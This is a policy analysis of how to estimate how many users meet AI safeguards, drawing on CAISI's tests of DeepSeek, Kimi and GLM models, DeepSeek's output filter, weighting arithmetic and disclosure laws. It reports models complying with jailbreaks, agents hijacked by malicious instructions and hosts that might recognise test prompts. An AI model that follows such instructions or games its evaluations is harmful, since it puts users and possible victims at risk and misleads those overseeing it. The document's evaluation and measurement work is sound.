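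The ChatGPT usage figures can still correct impressions based on the public counts. Games and roleplay made up only 0.4 percent of the ChatGPT messages, while roleplay made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. These are shares of different units, messages and tokens, but a difference that large must mostly reflect different users and uses. A refusal test built around OpenRouter's traffic would give roleplay far more weight than it has among ChatGPT's users.

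The ChatGPT sample is less informative about the people for whom safeguards matter most. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned, so the study has no data on what either group asked for.

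## Estimating how many users meet a safeguard

An analyst outside the companies has to combine usage figures and refusal figures from separate sources. The US government came close to doing this in September 2025, when it published safety tests of DeepSeek's models alongside figures on how quickly their use was growing.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were,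 on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter within four weeks of its release. That was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

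CAISI didn't estimate how many people the weak safeguards affected. The popularity and weak safeguards of DeepSeek's models aren't enough to show that many users are less protected. That also depends on how many people use the models, which configuration they get, what they ask for, and what they would have used otherwise.

### How many people use DeepSeek?

We can't work out the number of downloads, let alone users, from a growth rate of 1,000 percent alone, and the starting point was low because R1 came out in January 2025. The OpenRouter figure is more informative. It works out to about 24 million queries a week, while ChatGPT's users were sending more than 700 times as many messages a week that July. Many people used DeepSeek through its own app, which neither the growth rate nor the OpenRouter figure includes.

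Website traffic and downloads give very different pictures of the market. In the RAND study *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot sites from 135 countries. American models received about 93 percent of roughly 8.2 billion visits in August 2025. At that point, Chinese open models had just overtaken American ones in total downloads, and by January 2026 they had 72.7 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that Lambert and Brand studied.

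These figures differ because they cover different groups of people. Weighting refusal rates by downloads would give Chinese models more than half the weight, while weighting them by site visits would give those models at most 7 percent. Site visits are probably closer to the number of people who chat with a model, but one person can visit many times. They also miss people who run a model at home or reach it through another company's software.

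### Which DeepSeek did CAISI test?

According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, but it is plausible for DeepSeek's open models. If so, the 94 percent figure applies to a copy of R1-0528 without any filter that DeepSeek or another host might add.

DeepSeek adds a safeguard to its own service. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the original R1, describes it. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a set of safety rules. V3 checks the reply against the rules, and the system uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

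DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It used GPT-4o to grade each reply as safe (a relevant answer with suitable warnings), unsafe, or a rejection.

| | Unsafe | Rejection | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

The paper gives the first two columns, and the third is the remainder. The filter cut unsafe replies by two thirds and raised refusals almost fivefold, but the share of safe answers also fell by five points, so it must have blocked some of those too. Whether the filter helped users therefore depends partly on which behavior one counts.

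The filter's effect was larger on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1's safety score rose from 35.0 to 89.3 percent. The score without the filter was low partly because R1 wrote out copyrighted song lyrics on request, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, on an earlier version than the one for which CAISI reported 94 percent, so they can't show what share of CAISI's jailbreaks would have worked in the DeepSeek app. They are good evidence that the share could be very different from 94 percent.

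Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accuses NIST of blurring the differences between using DeepSeek's own app or API, running the weights at home, and using another company's host. The distinction is sound, and it matters just as much for refusals as for where people's data goes, which is what Hartford uses it to discuss. He is not neutral, since he makes uncensored models and considers the evaluation "a political hit piece". He is also wrong that CAISI left out other open models, since it included gpt-oss. DeepSeek's paper recommends that other companies add a filter similar to its own, but no public count shows how many have done so.

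### Whom do the safeguards protect?

The jailbreak and hijacking results concern different people. When someone jailbreaks a model to get help with a crime, a refusal protects the possible victims. Estimating that danger requires knowing how many people try this, and they may be a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's users. A hijacked agent harms its own user, so the relevant number is how many people let a DeepSeek agent read their email or run programs. Download and query counts don't separate either group from other users.

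How much protection people lose also depends on what they would have used instead. Someone who switches to an unfiltered R1-0528 gives up a good deal of protection if they were using GPT-5, but may gain some if they were using an uncensored model. Wang and Siler-Evans found that DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 did not draw visits away from other Chinese models. Some of its visitors may have been new to chatbots or come from American ones.

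CAISI's tests are strong evidence that a common jailbreak got past R1-0528's own safeguards, but weak evidence about how many people were worse off as a result.

### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI has not repeated this pairing of safety tests with adoption figures in its next four evaluations of Chinese models.

In December 2025, CAISI judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had not been widely adopted, because a month after release its Hugging Face downloads were 10 percent of R1's at the same age and less than 5 percent of gpt-oss's. These download counts are weak evidence of low use. Kimi K2 Thinking is far too large for most computers, so most people probably used it through a hosting service instead of downloading it, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop.

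The same evaluation tests for political censorship but includes no jailbreak results. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. Estimating how many users encounter this behavior would therefore require data on which languages they use as well as which models.

CAISI (2026) evaluated only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in tests. The testers published this a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably used a hosted copy.

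CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed safeguard results and describes the tested configuration much more precisely than the 2025 announcement did. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai, the Chinese developer, seemed to serve that version to its own users. It added no filter to GLM-5.2, to match what people get when they run the model themselves, but tested the closed American models with their public filters on. It warned that results might differ through Z.ai's API or another host.

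GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 overtly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working exploit as an agent. To estimate a single refusal rate for GLM-5.2, an analyst would have to know how often real users make each kind of request.

The samples are also small. A model that refused 26 percent of such exploit tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of refusing none of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore makes a high refusal rate very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the rate is zero or 10 percent.

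NIST has since published an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

### The calculation

If an analyst had all the data, the estimate itself would be easy. For each configuration, multiply the share of users who have it by the rate at which it shows the behavior, then add the results:

exposure = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here s₁ is the share of users in configuration 1 and r₁ is the rate for that configuration. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and DeepSeek must be counted partly in each or placed in a separate group for people who use both.

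In DeepSeek's tests, R1's replies to risky questions were unsafe 8.5 percent of the time with the company's filter and 25.2 percent without it. The overall rate depends heavily on how many of these questions go through the filter. Suppose everyone who uses R1 outside DeepSeek's own service has no filter. If 90 percent of the risky questions went through the official service, 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 25.2 = 10.2 percent of the replies would be unsafe. If only 10 percent did, the figure would be 23.5 percent. DeepSeek knows how much traffic its service handles, but nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer.

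The rate also needs a careful definition, because testers usually measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, not the share of people who ever meet a refusal. If a configuration refuses 10 percent of such requests, a person who sends ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the replies are independent.

Public data supplies only some of the terms:

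| What the formula needs | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Each model's share of use | Tokens by model on OpenRouter, some request totals, downloads, site visits |
| Each version's share | Tokens for separately listed releases on OpenRouter, little for apps |
| Each host's or filter's share | Almost nothing |
| Refusal rates for reference weights | Tests by CAISI, developers and academics |
| Refusal rates for live products | A few outside tests and company figures |
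| How many harmful requests people send | Almost nothing beyond OpenAI's estimates for users in distress |

### Three weightings, three answers

Using token shares in place of missing user shares can give a wrong estimate. In the invented example below, 1,000 users each use one model in one of three configurations: a consumer app with a filter, a coding service with no filter, or a local copy that someone has altered to refuse less.

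| | Consumer app | Coding service | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Requests per user per week | 20 | 240 | 200 |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of users | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of requests | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Share of tokens | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 40% | 10% |

The same three refusal rates give three different averages:

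- **By users:** 0.90 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 83.5 percent
- **By requests:** 0.45 × 90 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 percent
- **By tokens:** 0.18 × 90 + 0.72 × 40 + 0.10 × 10 = 46 percent

The average by users is the chance that a randomly chosen user would be refused after sending one harmful request. The average by requests is the share of all harmful requests that the model refuses, if harmful requests make up the same share of requests in each configuration. The average by tokens isn't useful for measuring refusals, because a long prompt shouldn't count more than a short one.

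Even the request-weighted figure is misleading if people choose a configuration because it refuses less. Suppose 1 percent of requests in the app and the coding service are harmful, but 10 percent on the local copy are. The three configurations would receive 180, 120 and 1,000 harmful requests. The model would refuse 162, 48 and 100 of them, or 24 percent of the total. A safeguard that 90 percent of users have could therefore miss most harmful requests.

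### How wide is the uncertainty?

Testers who can examine only some channels can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of users who meet a safeguard. Suppose the audited channels cover 5 percent of users, and 60 percent of those users meet the safeguard. The audited users who meet it make up 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent of all users. The true share is therefore between 3 percent, if none of the other users meet it, and 3 + 95 = 98 percent, if all of them do.

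This range is 95 points wide because 95 percent of users come through channels that nobody audited. Better tests of the audited channels would barely change the range. If the figure for those channels were 65 percent instead of 60, the range would shift by a quarter of a point, to between 3.25 and 98.25 percent.

An analyst can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing users. If between 40 and 90 percent of them meet the safeguard, the overall share lies between 41 and 88.5 percent. This range is only as reliable as the assumption. OpenRouter's customers often supply their own system prompts, so they are a poor guide to people who use consumer apps.

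New data on a large channel would be more convincing. Suppose a company whose app has 50 percent of all users reported that 80 percent of them meet the safeguard. The share of all users known to meet it would rise to 3 + 40 = 43 percent, and only 45 percent of users would remain unaudited. The range would shrink to 43 to 88 percent without any assumption about the unaudited users, as long as the company's figure was right and its users didn't overlap with those already counted.

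### Repeated tests of live endpoints

Testers could send the same prompts to each developer's API, several hosts and a self-hosted copy, then repeat the test every month. The API charges would be small, and the results would give separate rates for the configurations people can buy instead of a single rate for the reference weights. CAISI could have added Z.ai's API and a few hosts to its GLM-5.2 tests.

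Consumer apps are harder to test because their safeguards may depend on a user's age, plan or past messages. Testers would need many realistic accounts, and the company might suspend them for sending harmful requests.

A host could also learn to recognize the test prompts and treat them more strictly. Keeping the prompts private, as CAISI does with its safeguard tests, makes this harder, but Hartford objects that outsiders can't check results from private benchmarks. A compromise would be to publish each set after a few months and replace it.

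Live tests measure rates and can't reveal how many people use each configuration. They are most useful together with one of the other sources.

### Panels and donated conversations

A research group could recruit a representative panel of people and ask them to install software that records which AI products they use and whether each reply is a refusal. The group could then estimate what share of people encounter refusals across competing companies' products, which no company can do from its own records. The data would also show what real requests look like.

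Panels are less useful for rare and serious cases. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a panel of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about 15 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, too few to compare versions or age groups.

The people who matter most to the estimate may also refuse to join. Few would agree to be recorded while asking an uncensored model for help with a crime, and someone in distress may not want a researcher to read the conversation. Software on the participant's device could better protect privacy by classifying each reply and sending back only the category. Researchers would then have to trust the classifier, unless some participants let them check a sample of replies.

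Donated conversations are easier to collect because people can hand over their existing chat history. But volunteers may delete embarrassing chats first, and an exported history may not show which model answered or whether a filter was triggered.

### Logs that platforms already hold

Platforms hold much of the missing information on shares. Hugging Face's paid request logs include the user agent, a line of text that identifies the software making each request. A publisher could use it to separate automated tests from programs that people run on their laptops. The publisher's count of users would still be rough, because the logs distinguish people by account if they have signed in and by internet address if they haven't. The count could therefore include one person twice or treat an entire office as one user.

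OpenRouter could publish more, since it handles requests to the models and not just downloads of their files. It could report the number of customer accounts per model, each host's share of a model's requests, and how often a filter blocked a prompt, all without anyone reading the prompts. But an account may belong to an app with a million users, so the account counts would still understate how many people use some models.

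Publishing exact figures for small groups could reveal a customer's traffic to its competitors, for example if only one company used a model through a given host. OpenRouter could avoid this by leaving out groups below a minimum size and rounding the rest. It would also need to watch for developers who open many accounts to make a model look popular.

### Company reports

Reports from the companies would narrow the range most, because a few consumer apps have so many of the users. A useful report would list each model version and product, the number of weekly users, and how many of them met a refusal, a filter, a switch to another model, or the rules for teenagers. It would also give the error rates of the system that produced these counts. Anthropic's launch figure for how often Fable 5 switched to another model already covers one safeguard in one version, but it would be more useful with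 a count of users and regular updates.

Companies can influence these numbers by choosing the definitions and tests. For example, a company could report fewer refusals by counting partial refusals as helpful answers. The evaluation of V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter, although it measured capability rather than safety. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but only a model about eight months old on those CAISI had chosen in advance. Fixed definitions, a regular schedule and an outside auditor with access to the logs would make it harder for companies to skew the numbers in their favor.

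Companies could reasonably object that detailed figures would help competitors, and would help attackers find the version with the weakest filter. The public could instead get rounded figures after a delay, while a regulator could get the exact ones immediately. Because these would be totals rather than conversations, they would intrude less on privacy than a panel would, provided that companies withheld figures for very small groups.

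None of these reports would cover people who run a model at home, so estimating their number would still require a survey or panel.

### Do any laws require such reports?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including details such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to disclose how many people use each version of a model or how often a safeguard applies.

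New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and has the same gap. Both laws focus on disasters, so they would reveal little about how a chatbot answers someone who is thinking about self-harm. They also apply to companies that train frontier models, so a host that only serves another company's open-weight model would normally have no duty to report.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to document the channels through which they distribute a model. For the most powerful models, they also report to the EU's AI Office on how people use the model and how safeguards differ between versions. These descriptions could help an analyst list the configurations, but the code doesn't require a user count for each one, and the full reports aren't public.

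Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms and search engines above a certain size to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Lawmakers could extend this to AI products by requiring user counts for each model version and the share of users who met each main safeguard. They would have to cover hosts as well as developers, or the figures would leave out many people who use open-weight models.
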